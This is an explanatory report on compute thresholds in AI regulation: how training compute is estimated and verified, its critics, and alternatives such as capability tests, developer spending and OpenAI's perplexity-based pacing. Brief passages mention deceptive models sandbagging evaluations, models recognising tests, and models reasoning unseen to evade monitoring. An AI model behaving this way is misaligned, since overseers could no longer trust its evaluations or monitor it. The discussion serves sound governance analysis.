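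Effective compute is meant to correct for better algorithms. If a new method needs only 10^25 FLOP to match performance that used to take 4 × 10^25, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25. Calculating it requires a test of performance, and researchers don't agree on one. If the test is a benchmark, effective compute has all the weaknesses of benchmarks. Heim and Koessler think it is useful inside companies, some of which use it to decide when to run safety tests, but they advise regulators against using it for now.

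The table omits cost, which Erben and colleagues consider separately. A cost threshold contains much the same information as a compute threshold and is easier for the public to understand. But regulators would also have to adjust it as computation gets cheaper, and there is no standard for whether to include salaries or failed experiments. They conclude that cost is workable but offers "little upside".

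The number of users is a good guide to how many people an accident could affect. But it is usually unknown until release, and it is irrelevant if someone steals the model before then. Heim and Koessler suggest adding it to a compute threshold later, to catch unusually popular models.

Capability evaluations are the strongest alternative and track risk more closely than compute does, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the score, and a failed task doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since a better prompt might bring it out. A developer, or a deceptive model itself, could also lower the score on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Pistillo and colleagues add that two competent evaluators can choose different tests and reach different conclusions about the same model, which is a problem if the result determines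 whether a law applies.

Compute rates only "medium" on the most important criterion, below evaluations and risk estimates. It does better than they do on practical grounds, in large part because developers know the figure in advance and outsiders can check it. Knowing the figure in advance matters much less if a rule applies only after release, and the benefit of outside checking depends on whether the checks work.

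### Notice before training

Developers can estimate a training run's compute before there is a model to evaluate. A large run usually takes two to six months, which gives a regulator time to prepare. Erben and colleagues list six points at which a developer could give notice.

| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Maximum available compute, approximate model size | Very uncertain |
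| Architecture design | 1–3 months before | Design and amount of data | Still quite uncertain |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A tested design | Methods may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and chips | Little time for the regulator |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual speed of the chips | Major resources already committed |
| End of training | 2–6 months later | Exact total | Too late for prevention |

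They favour the fourth, when the developer has fixed its plans but has not yet spent most of the compute. The study's summary says developers typically settle their compute allocation three to four weeks before training, whereas the detailed table says days to two weeks. This discrepancy is small compared with a run of several months, but it could shift the start of the AI Act's two-week notification period.

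In an early notice, a developer can state the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest planned duration, but can't say much about danger. A developer that wants to contest the EU's presumption at this stage has no test results and can do little more than compare its design with existing models. Erben and colleagues would therefore ask for a fuller report after training and another when the model is final. They also mention having developers predict the results of later tests, which would give the regulator something useful earlier. A developer whose predictions are badly wrong may not understand how its model will behave, and the regulator could ask more of it.

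All this assumes that training has a clear beginning. A developer that updates a model continuously doesn't commit to training at a single moment. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer should give notice when it adopts a training plan that will pass the threshold within a set period.

### Checking a declared figure

A developer could report too low a figure, or it could keep quiet about a run altogether. These call for different checks.

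Erben and colleagues would have the regulator check a reported figure by comparing the hardware-based estimate with the one based on the model's design. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The study treats a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. For gaps in between, the regulator can only ask for more detail. The comparison is good at catching mistakes and careless fraud, but a developer that understated its tokens and its chip-hours by the same factor would produce two estimates that still agreed. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing documents can't detect deliberate fraud, because the developer supplies them all.

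Electricity offers a third estimate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of AI models, gives a formula for the power that a training cluster draws. For H100s it works out as follows:

- 700 watts per chip × 1.82 for the rest of the server × 1.08 for cooling and other losses ≈ 1.38 kilowatts
- 7 million chip-hours for a run of 10^25 FLOP × 1.38 kilowatts ≈ 9.7 million kilowatt-hours

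A developer that declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP after using 40 million kilowatt-hours would have to explain why it used so much electricity for that amount of computation. This check is strongest if the electricity figure comes from the power company's meter and not from the developer. Even then, the meter reading covers everything in the building, so it doesn't separate training from other work.

Cloud companies can provide better evidence. Billing records showing tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, all busy for weeks, are a strong sign of a large training run. A regulator can also use the number of chips and the rental period to calculate the most computation that the customer could have done. Even at 8 bits and 50% utilisation, for example, 1,000 H100s perform only about 5 × 10^24 operations in 60 days, so a customer with no other compute can't have crossed the EU's threshold. A high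 figure is less conclusive, since the customer may have used the chips for something other than training.

Getting the records is the harder part. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and that the Commission's authority to demand data from cloud companies is unclear. Some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider, which makes the provider an unreliable source. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for the records and submits them as proof.

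### Finding an undeclared run

If a developer reports nothing, the regulator has to work out who could have trained a large model. Egan and Heim proposed one way to do this, a know-your-customer scheme in which cloud companies would identify their biggest customers, as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules. The 2023 executive order included a basic version for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Such schemes don't cover developers that own their data centres.

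For those, Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large computing clusters. Some companies announce their purchases, as Meta did with 350,000 H100s. Chip sellers could report large sales, and as a last resort governments could look for hidden sites with satellite images or data on electricity use. The study offers the executive order's register of clusters as a model, but its threshold, equal to at least 50,000 H100s, was too high for this purpose. At 40% utilisation, about 32,500 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and 3,250 can complete one of 10^25. To catch the smaller run, a register would have to include clusters of a few thousand chips, which a great many organisations own. The study's observation that few companies have enough hardware is therefore much more convincing for the American threshold of 10^26 than for the European one of 10^25.

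A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, since more compute tends to mean better scores, and question any developer whose model does unusually well for its declared total. The same test could flag a released model that nobody had declared. But it can't distinguish an efficient developer from a dishonest one. DeepSeek-V3, which Erben and colleagues cite as an example of improving efficiency, might well have failed this test even with an accurate declaration. The regulator must also be able to try out the model, so this method misses any that a company keeps for internal use.

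Whistleblowers could report large training runs, which involve many people at the developer and often at a cloud company. An EU directive already protects workers who report breaches of EU law. Whistleblowing is probably the best method available today for learning what a company does with its own chips before it releases anything.

Under a more ambitious proposal, chips would record their own activity. Inspectors would regularly read these records and track chips from the factory onwards, which would expose false declarations and secret training runs. The technology was not available when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025. The scheme would also need cooperation from governments, chipmakers and cloud companies worldwide. Without new laws or international agreements, they expect comprehensive verification to remain limited.

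The "high" rating for outside verification is therefore partly a forecast. A regulator that can demand documents can do a decent job of checking companies that report in good faith, including most well-known developers, whose models are too prominent to hide. The rating is too generous for companies willing to lie.

### How reliable outside estimates are

People outside government usually have no declared compute figure to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that companies are most secretive about training data, training compute, and the use and impact of their main models after release. Stanford HAI's article on the index, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, describes the entire industry as "systemically opaque" on these subjects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That drop probably exaggerates the change, because the index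 added several companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made some indicators harder to satisfy.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of the most compute-intensive models. It says that outsiders can still estimate training compute independently. Those estimates rest on much weaker evidence, however, because the missing numbers are the main inputs to both standard formulas.

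Many of the public figures come from Epoch AI. When a developer gives enough detail, its researchers prefer to count operations from the model's design, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. OpenAI's image model ImageGPT, from 2020, shows how the hardware method works with partial information. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which the chip peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s, and 30% utilisation:

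- 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

When even the chip time is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses these curves to estimate the compute that would normally produce the model's scores, and checks whether the estimate stays similar when it omits some of them. This works best when the models in the comparison were trained with similar efficiency. Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude these estimates from studies of how compute relates to benchmark scores, since including them would make the reasoning circular.

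Epoch AI labels each entry by its uncertainty, with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The table's last two columns show how high an estimate must be for its whole range to lie above a legal threshold.

| Label | Typical evidence | 90% range | Clearly above 10^25 | Clearly above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Full details, or only utilisation guessed | Within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
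| Likely | Further details unclear, such as the number format | Within a factor of 10 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | Within a factor of 31 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the evidence is second-hand. With such weak evidence, the usual figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a range of about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, which includes both legal thresholds. No model to date would be clearly above 10^26 on evidence of that quality, not even GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27, although reports of its chip numbers and training time may justify a narrower range. Epoch AI also records fine-tuning compute separately, whereas the EU counts it towards the total, so even an accurate estimate may not match the legal total.

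This uncertainty affects companies that build on other people's models more than it affects the Commission, which can demand the real figure. The Commission sets the limit at a third of the original model's compute. For a model with the same estimated compute as GPT-4, that is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true limit could be anywhere from 2 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A cautious company would do better to treat the original figure as unknown and stay below the Commission's fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

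## The case for judging capability or the developer instead

Critics of compute thresholds generally accept that regulators must choose which models to examine, but they think counting operations is a bad way to choose. Many would look instead at what a model can do, and some would regulate the company that built it. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another measure, how well a model predicts text, for voluntary limits shared by AI companies.

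### Hooker's critique

Hooker (2024) made the most detailed early case against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker, who then headed a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues that FLOP is not a meaningful measure of risk and that a fixed number is not an effective way to reduce risk.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP makes most sense if models become noticeably more dangerous near that level. To set it well, lawmakers would have to predict which abilities appear at which scale, and Hooker argues that nobody can. Researchers have shown that scaling laws hold for a model's error in predicting text, but performance on tasks is much less regular. Code generation has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Hooker found no justification for 10^25 or 10^26 in any of the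 policies that use them. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise more rare details from their training data, which can leak private information. But researchers have found both effects in models far below either threshold.

This argument is weaker against a threshold that only selects models for testing. The first filter that Heim and Koessler defend only requires that new dangers tend to appear first in the largest models, not that there is a sudden change at a particular number of operations.

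Hooker's main evidence is that small models increasingly outperform large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their average score on a set of tests, the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters.

These comparisons use the number of parameters, whereas the laws count operations. Falcon 180B's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion:

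- Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP
- Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but used only about five times as much compute. BLOOM, an older model trained on about 366 billion tokens, took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Llama-3 8B used. Newer models achieve more with each operation, but part of the success of small models comes from training them on far more text. All of these models with known totals are also below 10^25 FLOP, so comparing them can't establish whether the legal thresholds separate stronger models from weaker ones.

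Transformer's article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, accepts that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones. But it argues that the frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so a regulator looking for unprecedented abilities should start with the largest training runs.

That reply has since become harder to defend. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less. California's definition of a frontier model therefore leaves out most of one leading developer's recent models. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The highest estimates for GPT-6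 Astra, a competitor, are about ten times the threshold. The disclosure is much stronger evidence than the leaderboard, because it concerns the models that the threshold is meant to identify.

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, adds that thresholds give companies another reason to train with less compute. The effect is probably small, because runs of this size cost well over $100 million, which already gives developers a strong reason to economise.

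Hooker also complained that no policy explained how to count operations for mixture-of-experts models or for several models averaged together. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines settle much of this for the EU. The American state laws list the stages of training that count but don't give a method for counting the operations.

Hooker proposes ranking models each year on an index of several measures and examining the top 5% to 10%. The index could include compute, general performance and tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Governments would first have to state which risks worry them, since that determines which tests belong in the index. Regulators could also rank biological models separately from general-purpose ones. A percentile cutoff always gives regulators some current models to examine, though how many depends heavily on which models are ranked. The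 top 5% would be five models if 100 notable models were ranked each year, but could be thousands if the ranking included every modified model uploaded to a public website.

### Data, tools, access and use

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the same month, draws heavily on Hooker's essay and adds little independent evidence. Cohere had a commercial interest, since it competes with companies that train much larger models. The paper is useful mainly because it separates two assumptions behind the thresholds: that more compute means more capability, and that more capability means more risk. Either assumption can fail for AI. Cohere argues that doctors, by contrast, can use a fixed threshold for low birth weight because birth weight is directly related to the harm.

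The training data can matter more than the amount of training. The revoked US executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations only for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Hooker points out that a developer could keep such data below half of the total and face the 10^26 threshold instead. Galactica-120B, a science model that can work with biological sequences, would probably have escaped the lower threshold this way. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the lower threshold sixfold but did not appear more dangerous than earlier models.

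Developers can also make a finished model more useful, for both beneficial and harmful purposes, by connecting it to tools. For example, a search tool gives it current information about software flaws with little or no extra training compute. If the model can read very long documents, a user can supply the sensitive biological data that its developer left out of training. Many products also combine several models, all of which may fall below a threshold.

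Access affects the risk too. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and close accounts, but it loses that control once it publishes the parameters. Hooker describes two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which has had safety training. Both have the same status under a compute threshold, although one is much safer. The European Commission refuses to count safeguards when it classifies models. This is a reasonable answer to Hooker's example, especially for published models, because users can often remove the safety training.

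Heim and Koessler also don't propose compute thresholds for harms that depend mainly on how people use a model, such as discrimination. The disagreement is about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, where waiting to see how people use a model may mean acting too late.

### Defining frontier models by capability

The most direct replacement for a FLOP count is a legal definition based on what models can do. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado proposes that Congress assign the definition to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main body for testing AI models. CAISI would consult companies, define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update the definition regularly.

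Maldonado objects mainly that two models with identical capabilities can now face different rules because one took less compute to train. Some harmless models would need audits and risk frameworks that some dangerous ones would not. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would repeat the state threshold of 10^26 operations. She prefers the EU's underlying legal standard, which compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time.

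A capability definition would handle the Claude models well, since their low training compute would be irrelevant. But Maldonado doesn't name any tests or passing scores, which leaves the hardest part to CAISI. Suppose the law covered any model that could break into a certain practice network. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9^10), so the definition would have to specify the number of attempts. It would also have to specify the tools and the amount of expert help. These choices could each change which models the law covered, and evaluators have no agreed standard for making them.

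Any fixed test would also become outdated. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says that GPT-4 had largely mastered the benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so those tests could no longer distinguish between leading models. He expects further transformative abilities soon, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A regulator that relied on a list of known dangers could miss a new one.

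The definition would also apply late, because developers can't test a model before training it. They could get some earlier warning by testing unfinished versions, but an ability could still appear near the end of training or during later reinforcement learning.

### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies at the frontier of AI development instead of individual models. They suggest using a company's total spending on AI research and development as the trigger for regulation.

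Many of the dangers that worry regulators arise from a company's work as a whole. Thieves could steal any of its models, and its staff may use unreleased models to write code or design the next generation. A rule for the company can cover its security and internal procedures at all times, instead of dividing this work model by model. Banking supervisors likewise examine a bank as a whole and don't wait for one loan to exceed a certain size.

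McCandlish's disclosure makes this approach more attractive. A threshold of, say, $1 billion a year in AI research spending would cover a leading developer's models whether they took 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP to train. A company couldn't fall below it by making one training run more efficient, and its accountants already track its spending. They would still need rules about what counts as AI research, and a company could try to divide the spending among affiliates.

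A spending threshold could miss a small or new company that builds a powerful model. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would cost about $7 million to $9 million at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. That excludes salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, so it greatly understates what the company had to spend. But a later company can learn from published research or start from a published model, and may need to spend much less. A spending threshold therefore covers the first companies to reach a dangerous ability better than those that copy it afterwards. Compute thresholds share this weakness, since DeepSeek-V3 took less than 10^25 FLOP by the usual count.

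The working group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 was more sceptical of judging developers. Its June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, considered triggers based on the developer, the cost of building a model, the model itself and its effects after release. The group thought that general characteristics of a company, such as its number of employees, were mostly a poor guide in the current industry. This objection applies less to research spending, which follows AI development more closely than headcount does. Among the measures of cost, the group preferred training compute, but it recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes.

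The state laws take a company's revenue into account only after compute has brought a model within their scope, whereas a true developer-based rule would start with the company's size.

### Users and the EU's wider criteria

The EU already considers several of these factors when the European Commission decides whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the AI Act, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission also considers the model's reach. If a provider has made its model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the law presumes that the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion.

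A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and used by more than 10,000 businesses enters the systemic-risk class only if its capabilities qualify or the Commission designates it. Under the Act, benchmarks and other indicators can also show high-impact capabilities. Harned notes that a developer therefore can't count on avoiding the rules by using a large model to train a smaller one with less than 10^25 FLOP.

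The number of users is much less useful for judging the risk of deliberate misuse than the risk of accidents, since one malicious user may be enough to cause harm. A published model may also have no registered users, because people can download it and run it on their own computers. User numbers are therefore better as an additional reason to examine a model than as the only one.

### How perplexity works

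The newest proposal is to use perplexity to measure the result of pre-training, instead of counting the operations that went into it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point in the text, the evaluator records the probability the model gave to the token that came next, then averages over the whole text.

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability:

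- Losses: 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08
- Average loss: 1.39
- Perplexity: e^1.39 ≈ 4

The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, its average loss is 0.92 and its perplexity is about 2.5. The average loss is also called log-perplexity, and a lower value is better.

Pachocki reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but the first to produce groundbreaking results scored about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 reduces perplexity only from about 2.5 to 2.1.

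### OpenAI's proposal to pace AI by perplexity

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone could be developing a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They call perplexity their closest approximation to a model's IQ, but would use it alongside other evaluations. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate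 safeguards before passing each successive threshold, and that the limits could rise over time. Reaching such a limit would have a much stronger consequence than reaching most compute thresholds, because the developer would have to stop advancing, not just file a report.

One clear advantage of perplexity over FLOP is that it still reflects a model's ability when pre-training methods improve. A better method can let a model reach the same perplexity with fewer operations, which lowers its FLOP count. This is why a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

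But perplexity is hard to compare between companies. It depends on the average loss per token, and models split text into tokens differently. If a model's total loss on a passage is 90, its average is 0.90 when the passage has 100 tokens and 1.00 when it has 90, even though the overall predictions are equally good. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Averaging per character would avoid the problem. The choice of text also matters, since a model trained mostly on prose will do badly on code. Pachocki acknowledges that companies are difficult to compare, and adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so progress will appear to slow as models approach that score, even if their abilities keep growing quickly.

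Companies could also make their perplexity scores worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that can never write the letter Z. The model gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, although it may be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to inspect the training data and algorithms. A limit would also let companies keep discovering better methods without using them, so they could catch up very quickly if the agreement collapsed.

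Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because slower progress would allow more time and an imperfect standard could improve. They would also like the proposal to restrict research on pre-training algorithms.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

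The biggest limitation of loss as a measure of capability is that it doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The Chinese report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家, 2026) gives the numbers.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
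|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Pachocki had already listed this weakness, so the two companies mostly disagree about how much it matters. Kaplan's figures suggest it matters a great deal, though the capability scores come from Anthropic's own index.

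Training compute reflects reinforcement learning better than perplexity does. The EU and the American states include reinforcement learning in their totals, so it raises a model's official FLOP count even when the model's pre-training loss stays the same. The count may still be below the threshold.

Kaplan also argues that a company could raise its measured loss at almost no cost without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Finally, he objects that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Models with larger pre-training runs also showed less misalignment in its automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for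 Fable 5.2. However, Kaplan cautions that these scores are hard to interpret because models have become better at recognising tests.

He does share part of OpenAI's concern, because models with stronger pre-training can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Along with loss, he would track capability after all training, test whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing outside auditors inside companies and delaying the use of a new model to build its successor. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

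### Which proposals would replace the FLOP count

Only some of the critics want lawmakers to abandon compute thresholds altogether.

| Proposal | Main basis for scrutiny or limits | Role of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hooker | Rank on an index of several measures | One part of the index |
| Cohere | Other measures, perhaps with a moving threshold | Replaced or supplemented |
| Center for Data Innovation | Capabilities defined by CAISI | Replaced |
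| Ball and Ramakrishnan | The developer's research spending | Replaced as the main trigger |
| EU Annex XIII | Capability, reach and other criteria | Kept, with a separate presumption above 10^25 |
| McCandlish | Capability and the speed of AI-assisted research | Kept |
| OpenAI | Perplexity with other evaluations | Separate voluntary limits |
| Kaplan | Loss, capability, evasion tests and research speed | Separate voluntary limits |

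Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability or compute thresholds are better "misguided", because the two supplement each other. They expect capability thresholds to become more important but still see a use for compute. Their position is convincing for capability tests, because even a law based entirely on capability would need a cheaper way to choose which models to test.

A developer's research spending could be that filter, which makes it a more direct alternative to FLOP. Lawmakers could also require testing for any model that exceeds a compute threshold or comes from a company above a spending threshold. Such a rule would cover Anthropic's models below 10^26 FLOP as well as a very large model from a new company. It would still miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

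## How well training compute predicts capability

Counting operations works as a first filter only if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Caputo (2025) noted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments had largely built their AI laws on this assumption, and warned that it was becoming less reliable as companies found other ways to improve models. The link is strong when developers use the same methods at different scales. It is much weaker between models from different years, and recent evidence suggests it has also weakened among the leading models of a single year.

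### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from the resources used to train it. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it in 2022 to more than 400 training runs. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is that from limited data. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

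Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer that spends more of it can raise N, D or both, and the predicted loss falls. But two models with the same compute can have different losses:

- 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94
- 280 billion parameters, 350 billion tokens: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.241 ≈ 1.98

Models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ in capability. DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used a similar amount of compute but has 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, too little text to make good use of its size. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

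Closing even a gap of 0.046 in loss takes a lot of compute. By the same formula, a developer that kept Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter could match the second model with about a third of the operations. At that ratio, going from the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the American one of 10^26 lowers the predicted loss from 1.85 to 1.80. A poor division between parameters and data can therefore raise the loss by about as much as this tenfold increase in compute lowers it.

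The exact numbers depend on the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate the formula in 2024 and got different constants, which shrink the first gap to about 0.02 and the second to about 0.03. Under either set of constants, more compute reliably lowers the loss for a given method and a sensible balance of parameters and data. This is the best evidence in favor of compute thresholds.

### From lower loss to new abilities

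Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but loss is an average over all the test text. Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from material about dangerous pathogens, and a new model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. The typical probability it gives the correct token rises from about 5% to 37%, a large improvement in that subject, but the overall loss falls by only 0.00002, too little to notice.

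Abilities can also appear abruptly while the underlying skill improves smoothly. If a cyberattack takes 50 independent steps and a model can't go back and fix mistakes, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the attack in about 8% of attempts. The success rate rises to 36% at 98% per step and 78% at 99.5%. A developer that tested only the complete attack might see nothing worrying in one model and a serious danger in the next.

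Developers have had little success predicting which abilities a model will have at a given loss. In OpenAI's account of its loss figures, Jakub Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand at what loss GPT-4 would become able to reason in writing, or at what loss the later breakthroughs in mathematics and cybersecurity would appear. OpenAI could have used the scaling law to predict roughly what loss a planned run would reach, but not that the model would start solving open problems in mathematics.

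A model can also improve a great deal while its loss stays constant. thezvi points out that OpenAI's pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Most of the progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Since early 2026, by contrast, METR found that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster, while the rise in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index has not sped up nearly as much, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A threshold on training compute therefore depends on how compute affects loss and how loss affects ability, and the second relationship is not stable.

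### How fast training methods improve

The first link also changes over time, because better methods reach the same loss with fewer operations. The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 400 language models tested on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text long used as a benchmark. About 231 of these, spanning 2012 to 2023, had enough published detail to use.

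Retraining hundreds of old models would have been impractical, so Ho and colleagues added time to the Chinchilla formula. They replaced the number of parameters with an "effective" number that grows each year even if the real one doesn't:

N_eff = N × e^(g × years)

They did the same for training tokens, with a separate growth rate, and chose the rates that best fit the losses in their data. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two reductions multiply. If the parameters and tokens needed for a given loss each halve every 16.8 months, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months.

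Their central estimate is also 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They compared about 90 versions of the model by leaving out data points and checking how well each version predicted them. The ten best versions together gave a similar median, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Ho and colleagues estimate that from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so most of the progress came from scale. In a separate breakdown, they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in predictions to compute and the rest to algorithms.

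The estimate is a limited guide for lawmakers because it covers only pre-training and can't separate better algorithms from better data. Newer methods also tended to appear alongside larger training runs, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Ho and colleagues never observed a 22,000-fold, or even a 10,000-fold, saving in compute between any two models in their data. They warn that some innovations may help only large models, so their results aren't evidence that a very small modern model could match a very large old one.

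### Where the savings came from

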